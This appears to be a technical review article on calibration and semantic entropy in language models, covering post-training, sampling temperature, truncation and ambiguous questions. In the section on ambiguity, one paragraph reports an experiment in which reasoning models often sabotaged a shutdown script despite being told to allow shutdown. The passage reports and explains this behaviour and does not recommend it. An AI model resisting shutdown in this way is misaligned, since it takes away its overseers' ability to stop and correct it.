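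The adjustments also have to be easy to learn, and they may not be for a model that writes one token at a time. To make Paris answers less likely, the model has to change the probabilities of the first token, before it has written any of the answer. The correct change for each token depends on *g*, the probability that the finished answer will fall in the favourite class if the model continues with that token. The token's new probability is proportional to its old one times 1 + *g*(*e*<sup>τ</sup> − 1). With *τ* = −0.44, this factor is 0.64 for "Paris", where *g* is 1, and 1 for "Rome", where *g* is 0. For "It's", which could lead to either city, *g* might be 0.5 and the factor 0.82. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from these values, but not that training will find one.

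Given these steps, a base model should be calibrated when it can predict its own answer distribution before it writes the first token. It only has to predict that it would say Paris about 70% of the time, not whether Paris is correct, so a researcher can check this condition without an answer key.

The prediction covers only the most common answer. If another answer appears in 20% of samples, it isn't necessarily right 20% of the time. The prediction also requires questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on some datasets, such as TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

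### Base and instruct models compared

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared base models with instruct models, which are post-trained to follow instructions. The four datasets were GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, the trivia questions of TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were difficult for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each prompt contained five worked examples showing the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right.

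| | Short answer or full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Base** | Well calibrated in nearly every test | Underconfident |
| **Instruct** | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Calibration of base models did not improve with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Answering in a word or a sentence also made little difference. This fits the theory, which requires only the meaning of the answer to be predictable, not its wording.

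A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, the researchers trained a small add-on to immediately output the final answers the model would give to GSM8K problems. The closer the add-on came to the model's real answer distribution, the better calibrated the model tended to be. The theory predicts this correlation, but the experiment covered only one model family and one dataset.

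Image classifiers also train on cross-entropy loss, but they are often badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between them and language models to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on unseen text rises, whereas developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss gets worse.

### Why chain of thought makes base models underconfident

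Suppose that on each of 100 mathematics problems, half of a model's reasoning chains reach the right number and the rest reach different wrong numbers. With 50 samples, the right answer wins the vote almost every time, so accuracy is close to 100%, but confidence is only 0.5. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in base models on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had a weak lead.

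Such a model could lower its loss by giving the winning answer more probability. To do this, it would have to favour the right chains from the first word, before it has computed where each chain will lead. Chain of thought helps because it lets the model compute answers it couldn't produce immediately, but this also breaks the condition for calibration. The theory predicts only that calibration may fail here. We can infer the direction of the failure from the vote being more accurate than the individual chains.

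Agreement can still rank answers well in this setting. Wang and colleagues found that, with chain of thought, agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. But a user who reads 50% agreement as a 50% chance that the answer is correct will badly underestimate how likely it is to be correct.

### What a reward does to the answer distribution

Cross-entropy loss is what statisticians call proper, meaning that it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A reward for correct answers isn't proper, so the model in Wagner and Abend's birth-date example earns the most reward by giving one date every time. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions for which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If it answers A with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. *Expected Return Causes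 Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough to concentrate the outputs, and that this is why careful tuning doesn't prevent this concentration.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{V(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{V(b)/\beta}}$$

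Here *π*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) is the starting probability of answer *a*, *V*(*a*) is its expected reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is calibrated, with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the results are:

| Penalty *β* | Probability of A | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 65% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 89% |

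A is right 60% of the time in every row. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out that the penalty prevents a complete collapse, because any answer that starts with a positive probability keeps one. The bottom row shows that this guarantee is little help to someone who draws ten samples.

The formula has the same exponential form as the adjustment in the equivalence theorem. In pretraining, the adjustment is the right size when confidence equals accuracy. In post-training, the reward and the penalty determine its size, and neither depends on calibration.

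Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example responses with the usual cross-entropy loss. A third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly miscalibrated.

### How often all the samples agree

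In the extreme case, all of a model's samples for a question give the same answer. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures how common this is with the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all ten samples fall into one answer class. Its main comparisons use 200 TruthfulQA questions at temperature 1.

| Model | Average number of classes in ten samples | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|
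| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 7.27 | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 7.87 | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 9.28 | 0% |
| … after SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| … after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.46 | 0% |
| … after SFT | 9.02 | 0% |
| … after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu-3) | 9.31 | 0.5% |

The jump in Qwen3-14B is large, and numerical precision can't explain it because both versions ran at the same precision. The other models changed much less. In Tulu-3, whose developers published their training recipe, only one of 200 questions ended up with one class.

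Liu attributes the collapse mainly to DPO. The evidence is thin, because 1.5% and 4.0% of 200 questions are only three and eight questions. The average number of classes in the Zephyr series fell by about as much during SFT (0.65) as during DPO (0.62), and in Tulu-3 it rose slightly after SFT. Qwen3-14B, which has by far the largest effect, has no public version from between the two stages.

Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on questions where all ten samples fall into a single class. This is true by definition, because the entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which AUROC counts as half a win. The figure would be the same for a model that got 99% of these questions right. Testing whether agreement predicts truth therefore requires comparing these questions with those on which the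 samples differ. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, Liu's semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.548, compared with 0.599 for the average entropy of the next-token probabilities within one answer. But Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, so post-training may not be the main cause of the low AUROC.

The single-cluster rate also depends heavily on the clustering rule. Liu's main method merges two answers if they share enough two-character sequences, which measures similarity of wording more than of meaning. This rule puts all the answers in a single cluster for 40% of the 790 questions, while clustering by embeddings does so for 79%. On the 200-question subset, an entailment classifier gives a rate of only 6–9%, compared with 28.5% for the character rule. Liu takes the embedding figure as evidence that the main method understates the problem, but embeddings can also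 merge answers that differ in meaning. Liu also reports that the rate rises from 28% to 55% as the character rule gets stricter, which is puzzling because requiring more overlap can only split clusters and should lower the rate.

Longer answers also reduce the rate. On 50 questions, it fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 10% with 100 tokens and 8% with 200, while the base model's rate stayed near zero.

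The base models averaged 9.26 classes out of ten, which is so close to the maximum that semantic entropy can't vary much between questions. Some of the difference between base and instruct models may simply reflect more uniform wording after post-training. All the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and ran in compressed 4-bit form, and Liu leaves open whether the results hold for large commercial models.

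### Diversity lost at each training stage

A larger study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), found that more of the loss occurred during SFT. It used Olmo 3, an open family of models with published versions from every stage. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories, and measured how far apart the outputs were in an embedding space. The table gives the average change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

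| Olmo 3 version (7 billion parameters) | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | one stage only | 93% |

Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from several sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where diversity disappears depends on the training data as well as the method. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the results for the two versions aren't independent. Turning off Think's reasoning lowered its accuracy but did not restore the diversity of its final answers.

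A model can lose diversity without losing calibration. On GSM8K, Think was right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. If its samples nearly always agree, its confidence is only slightly too high. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only, which excludes any narrowing caused by the removal of wrong answers. On mathematics, 57–64% of the narrowing remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, less than 10% remained.

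When a model's samples nearly all give the same answer, voting can't improve accuracy much. A majority vote over 16 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model and 0.4 points for Think. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can also make a model's answers more uniform on questions it can't solve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared the final answers in 256 responses per question before and after such training, for two small Qwen2.5 models. The entropy of the answers fell at every level of difficulty, even where the base model had almost never been right. On the harder questions, the responses often converged on a wrong answer, so agreement rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

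Variation in the reasoning can hide this narrowing. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) measures uncertainty about the next token separately from the entropy of final answers. Liu cites it as finding that reinforcement learning can raise next-token uncertainty while lowering answer entropy. The model then reasons in more varied ways but reaches fewer distinct answers.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured calibration directly in *BaseCal*, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. On TriviaQA, post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families were all less well calibrated than their base versions. In Olmo 2, every form of post-training they examined, including SFT, made calibration worse.

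That seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, in which SFT did little harm, but both results are consistent with the theory. Cross-entropy loss favours calibration on the training data. If that data consists of one teacher's confident answers, the model learns how often the teacher gives each answer rather than how often that answer is right. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can leave outputs either less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset, and that further fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases.

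### Restoring the link

Base models are often better calibrated, so one remedy is to use them as a reference. Tan and colleagues have the post-trained model write an answer, then average the probabilities its base version gives to the answer's tokens. The table shows the expected calibration error on TriviaQA, where lower is better.

| Post-trained model | Its own token probabilities | Its semantic entropy | Base model's token probabilities |
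|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.173 | 0.244 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.341 | 0.358 | 0.112 |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.027 |

The method doesn't need questions with known answers, but it requires access to the base model, which most companies don't release. It also works less well on harder questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the error with the base model's probabilities was between 0.23 and 0.32. A version that uses less compute trains a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal layer to the base model's, and gets most of the benefit.

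Other researchers change the reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that raising accuracy and lowering calibration error pull the weights in conflicting directions, so a combined objective compromises both. Their method separates the two objectives. On mathematics and code, it was as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning and substantially reduced overconfidence.

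*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains directly on agreement between samples. An ordinary correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers match. This method adds a reward that depends on the other samples for the same question. A correct sample earns the share of the others that agree with it, and a wrong one earns the share that disagree. If five of eight samples are correct, each correct one agrees with four of the other seven and earns 4/7, or 0.57. The three wrong samples earn 5/7, or 0.71, each if they all give the same answer, and 1 each if they give three different answers.

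This reward can't work alone, because a model that gives only scattered wrong answers gets the maximum reward. When Yu and colleagues tried it without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%. Combined with that reward, it worked well on three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1, the average calibration error over four question sets fell from 0.173 to 0.108, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.747 to 0.834. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the correctness reward alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions they used for training, it rose from 19% to 27% with both rewards and to 31% with only the correctness reward.

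The same experiment only weakly supports the claim that correctness rewards damage calibration. Training on correctness alone changed each of the three models' calibration error, averaged over the four sets, by about 0.01 at most. But all three had already been post-trained, so much of the harm may have come earlier.

Three of the four question sets were not used in training, and the combined method lowered the calibration error on all of them for all three models. The models learned to vary their answers more when those answers were likely to be wrong, so they must have some general indication of which answers those are. The disagreement between their samples is now partly a result of this training, rather than just a by-product of predicting text. Yu and colleagues tested only short answers, and longer texts would need a better way to judge whether two outputs agree.

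## How temperature and other sampling settings change the spread of answers

Training fixes a model's token probabilities, but the person drawing samples chooses the settings that control how those probabilities are used. Changing the temperature alone can shift a model's answers to the same question from almost complete agreement to wide disagreement. An entropy value therefore means little unless the reader knows the sampling settings.

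### One model, many entropies

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each answer is a single token. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 0.5 this means squaring. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and rescaling gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

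| *T* | Answer probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.008 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 78%, 20%, 2% | 0.594 | 9% |
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.898 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 47%, 33%, 19% | 1.038 | 0.06% |

The model is the same in every row.

Temperature's effect on entropy matters because it can change how questions rank by entropy, rather than raising or lowering all entropies together. This can happen with a question A, on which the model splits evenly between two answers, and a question B, on which one answer has probability 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each.

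| *T* | Entropy of A | Entropy of B | Top answer's share, A | Top answer's share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.464 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.228 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.693 | 1.524 | 50% | 38% |

Question A's possible answers are all equally likely, so changing the temperature doesn't change its entropy. Question B has one clear favourite and many unlikely answers. At low temperatures the unlikely answers rarely appear, so B looks less uncertain than A. As the temperature rises they appear more often, and B eventually looks more uncertain. The order switches at about *T* = 0.6 if we measure uncertainty by entropy, and at about *T* = 1.3 if we measure it by the vote share of the most common answer. Between those temperatures, B is more uncertain than A by entropy but less uncertain by vote share.

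Such reversals can happen only with at least three possible answers. With two, a higher temperature moves every split toward 50/50 but doesn't change how the questions rank by evenness of split. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so for a set of yes-or-no questions, AUROC computed from the exact probabilities is the same at every temperature.

### Temperature acts on tokens, not on answers

Real answers have more than one token, and the software applies temperature at each step:

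$$p_T(s) = \prod_t \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v \mid s_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

The sum in the denominator depends on the text so far, so the result is not just *p*(*s*)<sup>1/*T*</sup> rescaled. Suppose a model asked for a film's director starts with "David" 60% of the time and "Sofia" 40%. After "David" it is equally likely to write "Fincher" or "Lynch", and after "Sofia" it always writes "Coppola". Coppola is the most probable answer, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. Applying *T* = 0.5 to whole answers would raise Coppola to 47%. Applying it token by token instead raises "David" to 69%, which makes Coppola the least probable answer, at 31% against 35% for each of the others.

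Differences in wording can have a similar effect. Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.30 and three Paris sentences 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, each with a different first token. At *T* = 1, the Paris sentences have a combined probability of 70%, and the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. At *T* = 0.5, their share falls to 65% and the entropy rises to 0.65, so the lower temperature makes the model look less certain. As the temperature drops further, the entropy peaks near *T* = 0.2 and then falls to zero as the probability of "Rome" approaches 1 and all the samples agree on the wrong city.

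High temperatures cause a different problem by moving probability to unacceptable tokens. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) points out that grammar and meaning rule out most tokens in most contexts, yet softmax gives every token some probability. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the right token has probability 0.99, and 10,000 unacceptable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. The unacceptable tokens' combined probability rises to 9% at *T* = 1.2 and 50% at *T* = 1.5. If every step looks like this, the chance that a 20-token answer contains no unacceptable tokens is 82% at *T* = 1, 15% at 1.2 and almost 0% at 1.5.

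Verine and colleagues conclude that more entropy doesn't necessarily mean better coverage of the acceptable texts. In the simplified case they analyse, coverage typically rises with temperature to a peak, then falls. Past that peak, much of the extra disagreement between samples is noise.

Diffusion language models fill in the positions of a text in varying order rather than from left to right. A second temperature, the position temperature, controls how random that order is. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) proves, under some assumptions about the model, that raising the position temperature also increases semantic entropy.

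### What truncation removes

*Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) gives the usual definitions of the two truncation methods. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold *p*. In both cases, the remaining probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

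Temperature leaves every token some chance of being sampled, whereas truncation sets some probabilities to zero. If a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.91 and another 0.09, top-p at 0.9 removes the second answer. Every sample then agrees and the entropy is zero, although without truncation ten samples would all agree only about 39% of the time. With truncation, even 100 matching samples don't show how much probability the model gave to the removed answers.

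Top-k has no effect in this example unless *k* is 1, but it removes much of a flat distribution. If 200 first tokens are equally likely, *k* = 50 removes three quarters of them and lowers the entropy of that step from 5.30 to 3.91 nats. Truncation can therefore hide a minority answer to an easy question and much of the variation among answers to a hard one.

Truncation also helps by removing the unacceptable tokens in the tail. How well this works depends on the order of operations. In the example with 10,000 unacceptable tokens, top-p at 0.9 removes them all if the software truncates before applying *T* = 1.5. If it applies the temperature first, the right token has only half the probability, so top-p keeps about 8,000 of the unacceptable tokens to reach 0.9.

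Other decoding methods change the distribution more explicitly. Foodeei and colleagues tested one that makes a model start answers from each of ten likely first tokens. The answers varied more in meaning than those from ordinary sampling. But the method generates as many answers from a less likely token as from a more likely one, so the share of answers in each class doesn't estimate the answer distribution.

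### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but commercial services still return different texts for the same prompt at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

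The same prompt can get slightly different scores on different runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the main cause is server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The scores for one prompt therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. A more common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results as they arrive, but the post notes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that a typical run of a network usually contains no addition of this kind.

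A tiny rounding difference matters only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. It can then change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may differ. This is common in long outputs because they have many tokens where it can happen. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page about the post, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Software whose sums don't depend on batch size made all the runs match but reduced speed by about 34%.

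The 80 outputs are different strings, but they may contain far fewer different answers. They also don't show how probable the model makes each answer. At temperature zero, an answer with a probability of 0.3 never appears if the leading token is well ahead at every step, while an answer nearly tied with the leading one may appear often. At *T* = 1, the same rounding differences change the probabilities only slightly, so they add little to the usual variation between samples.

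### Which temperature predicts errors best

Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, tested several temperatures on trivia questions with OPT, a family of base models from 2022, and found the highest AUROC at 0.5. They explained this as a compromise, since higher temperatures made the samples more diverse but less accurate. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the *Nature* study. Accuracy may hardly change between 0.5 and 1, since *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found no significant difference in accuracy on multiple-choice questions between temperatures of 0 and 1.

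Later studies found no single best temperature. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on four question sets, with five samples per question and temperatures from 0.1 to 1. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 for Falcon-40B and at 1.0 for the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best temperature for Falcon-40B was 0.3.

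Their solution is to draw each of the five samples at a different temperature (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1). They compared this mixture with two fixed temperatures. One was the ideal temperature, chosen using the test results, and the other was the temperature that worked best on average for other models and question sets. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for four combinations of model and question set.

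| Model and questions | Ideal fixed temperature | Mixture | Best average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B, SVAMP | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.654 |
| Falcon-40B, TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.754 | 0.735 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, biomedical | 0.773 | 0.739 | 0.773 |

Across all models, question sets and uncertainty measures, the mixture fell short of the ideal by 3.8% on average, compared with 5.3% for the best average temperature and 5.9% for a random one. Cecere and colleagues describe the mixture as statistically on a par with the ideal, though the third row suggests that this is partly because the error margins are wide. The mixture is a sensible default for someone who can't tune the temperature, but its five samples come from five different distributions, so their entropy doesn't estimate the entropy of any single distribution.

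The best temperature may also lie above 1, a range Cecere and colleagues didn't test. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's score for detecting errors by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.548 at *T* = 0.3 to 0.699 at *T* = 1 and 0.773 at *T* = 1.4. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) offers a possible reason. On easy and medium mathematics problems, next-token entropy rose much faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in right ones, so raising the temperature separated the two. But on hard problems, right solutions didn't reliably have low entropy. The best temperature also depends on the task. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that 0.7 to 1.0 worked best for estimating the probability of a label in content moderation.

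In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) took about 60,000 questions with known answers from each of three question sets and adjusted the temperature to make the model's token probabilities fit the answers better. They then used 2,000 further questions to choose between versions of the fit. For three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fitted temperatures ranged from 1.00 to 2.41. For Qwen2.5-7B with count-based class probabilities, the table compares the fitted temperature with whichever traditional setting, 0.5 or 1, did better.

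| Question set | Fitted *T* | Calibration error, best traditional | Calibration error, fitted | AUROC, best traditional | AUROC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD (source text given) | 1.75 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

On the two sets without a source text, fitting the temperature halved the calibration error but improved the ranking only a little. On SQuAD, where the model was already well calibrated, the reverse happened. Lamb and colleagues also tried fitting a separate temperature for every token, but this usually did worse. They think such a method uses its flexibility to fit filler words that don't affect the meaning.

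Fitted temperatures above 1 are what we'd expect if post-training makes models overconfident. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found an even higher temperature, 3.3, for Gemma 3 12B when it had to choose between two possible latitudes for a place. At that temperature, a probability of 95% becomes 71%. But a higher temperature can't undo everything post-training does. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), further training brought most of the models closer to a target distribution than any temperature between 0.5 and 5 did.

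### The model's own distribution or the best predictor

The argument for *T* = 1, the temperature used in pretraining, is strongest for base models. Nakkiran and colleagues expect pretraining to make easy reductions in loss, so changing the temperature should not lower the loss further on text like the training data. For a post-trained model, *T* = 1 still gives the distribution that the network computes, but that distribution is often miscalibrated.

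Even for a base model, sampling at *T* = 1 can produce unacceptable tokens, because softmax gives every token some probability. The chance of sampling at least one grows with the length of the answer. Some of the variation among samples at *T* = 1 therefore comes from these tokens rather than from doubt about the answer or from real alternatives.

A fitted temperature catches errors better but is hard to interpret as a fact about the model. For count-based confidence, Lamb and colleagues' fitted value for Llama 3.1 was 1.26 on TriviaQA, 1.38 on SQuAD and 2.00 on Natural Questions. The weights stayed the same while the questions and answer key changed, so the fitted confidence combines the model's probabilities with outside information about how often it is wrong. Chen and colleagues object more generally that settings such as temperature have no outside justification, and that a good score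 may come from a chance match between a setting and a task. Testing on new questions reduces that risk, but the score still doesn't measure what the model believes.

The choice of sampling settings should depend on the purpose. *T* = 1 without truncation is the least arbitrary setting for describing what a model learned. A developer who wants to flag errors in a product should fit the temperature on one set of questions and check it on another. Someone who wants to know how often users will see contradictory answers should sample with the product's actual settings.

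### Comparing models and testing results

Raw entropies and vote shares from different sampling settings aren't comparable. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) sampled from most of its models at *T* = 1 without truncation, but used LLaMA 2's default settings of *T* = 0.6 and top-p 0.9. Lower entropy for LLaMA 2 could come from those settings alone. Comparing AUROCs would still be fair for the systems as people use them, though not for the models themselves.

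Two models sampled at the same temperature can differ in how much their answers vary, even if they rank all tokens identically. If one model's raw scores were exactly twice the other's, for example, it would have lower entropy at any shared temperature, and would need *T* = 2 to produce the distribution that the other has at *T* = 1. Comparing them at *T* = 1 is legitimate if the claim is about their default distributions. To compare how sure they are, it is better to calibrate each one on the same questions, so that a probability of 0.7 means the same for both.

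Rescaling the entropy doesn't remove the effect of temperature. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides it by log *k*, where *k* is the number of samples, to make scores comparable between sample sizes. This puts every score between 0 and 1, but it can also create differences between sample sizes, since an even split between two answers scores 0.30 with ten samples and 0.15 with 100.

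Token probabilities are easier to compare across sampling temperatures. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a popular program for running models, typically report them at *T* = 1 whatever temperature the sampling uses. Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy at *T* = 0.5 then combines samples from one distribution with weights from another, which can mislead.

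To test whether a result survives a change of temperature, a researcher can repeat the experiment at several values chosen in advance, such as 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.4. The researcher must keep the graded answer, the number of samples, the clustering rule and the truncation the same throughout, because otherwise accuracy or measurement error changes along with the spread. If the claim is that a model is more uncertain about some questions than others, the researcher should count how many pairs of questions change order, when ranked by uncertainty, as the temperature changes. If the claim is that one model is more uncertain than another, the researcher should vary the two models' temperatures separately, because the same temperature need not be an equivalent setting for both.

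*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that a model is more often right when the entropy of its answer falls at every step of its reasoning. The result held in a simple check at four temperatures. On 300 problems, accuracy was 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points higher for these answers at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, respectively.

*Inv-Entropy* proposes a method that also rewords the question. In the paper's main comparison, the method's lead over semantic entropy shrank from 0.22 at *T* = 0.3 to 0.02 at *T* = 1.4, which is less than the margin of error. Anyone who tested only at the lower temperature would have greatly overestimated the method's advantage.

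*HACK* (2025) reports that models sometimes give wrong answers with low semantic entropy. It repeats the measurement at *T* = 0.5 to show that the finding doesn't depend on *T* = 1, and finds even more such errors. But a lower temperature usually reduces entropy for right and wrong answers alike. A temperature above 1 would have been a harder test, because the wrong answers would have had to stay consistent under more varied sampling.

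## Disagreement that does not come from ignorance

Samples drawn at fixed settings can disagree about something the model knows. The question may have several readings or several right answers. The model may have no preference among the options, or it may make a mistake in a long calculation that it usually gets right. Sample counts alone cannot distinguish these cases from guessing.

### Several readings

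When a question is ambiguous, a model that knows more can disagree with itself more. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" doesn't specify the film, and the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 version and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate a question's ambiguity from the part of that ambiguity a given model can act on. A model that knows both films may alternate between the two names, while one that knows only the 2016 film will answer Johansson every time. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, larger models generally knew more of the valid answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

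Ambiguous instructions can also make a model appear to have a motive. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance largely disappeared. Different samples had probably interpreted the unclear instructions differently.

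But a model's samples agree on many ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 sets of three matched questions. The first version has a single answer, the second accepts any of several answers, and the third lacks so much context that no reading is more defensible than another. The five models tested (GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters) almost never asked what the third version meant. They picked a reading and answered with apparent confidence, so uncertainty scores were lower for these questions than for clear questions that the models got wrong. Low entropy is therefore poor evidence that a question is clear.

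### Several correct answers

Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" A model that gives each of them a third of the time is always correct, but its answers have a semantic entropy of 1.10 nats and a vote share of only 0.33.

*Why Don't You Know?* measures the effect with the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the remaining answers improve when a system discards the most uncertain ones. Random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives semantic entropy's average scores across the five models.

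| Questions | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.589 |
| Several correct answers | 0.429 |
| Single answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 |
| All three kinds mixed | 0.425 |

All 16 uncertainty methods in the study did worse, on average, when a question had several correct answers, although 7 of them scored slightly higher for one of the models. *MAQA* (2024), an earlier study, also found that multiple correct answers hurt error detection more than ambiguous wording did.

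In programming, many different correct answers do the same thing, so better clustering can remove some of the disagreement among samples. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) puts two programs in one class if they behave identically on all inputs. It checks this with symbolic execution, which runs a program on placeholders instead of particular values, up to a fixed depth.

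### Indifference

One group of researchers gave models many forced choices, such as which of two countries' citizens to save, and inferred preferences from how often the models picked each option. Graham and colleagues object that a model without a preference still has to name a country, so weak cues, such as associations with the country's name, may decide its answer. In that case, a 70/30 split in its answers would not show a mild preference or uncertainty about any fact.

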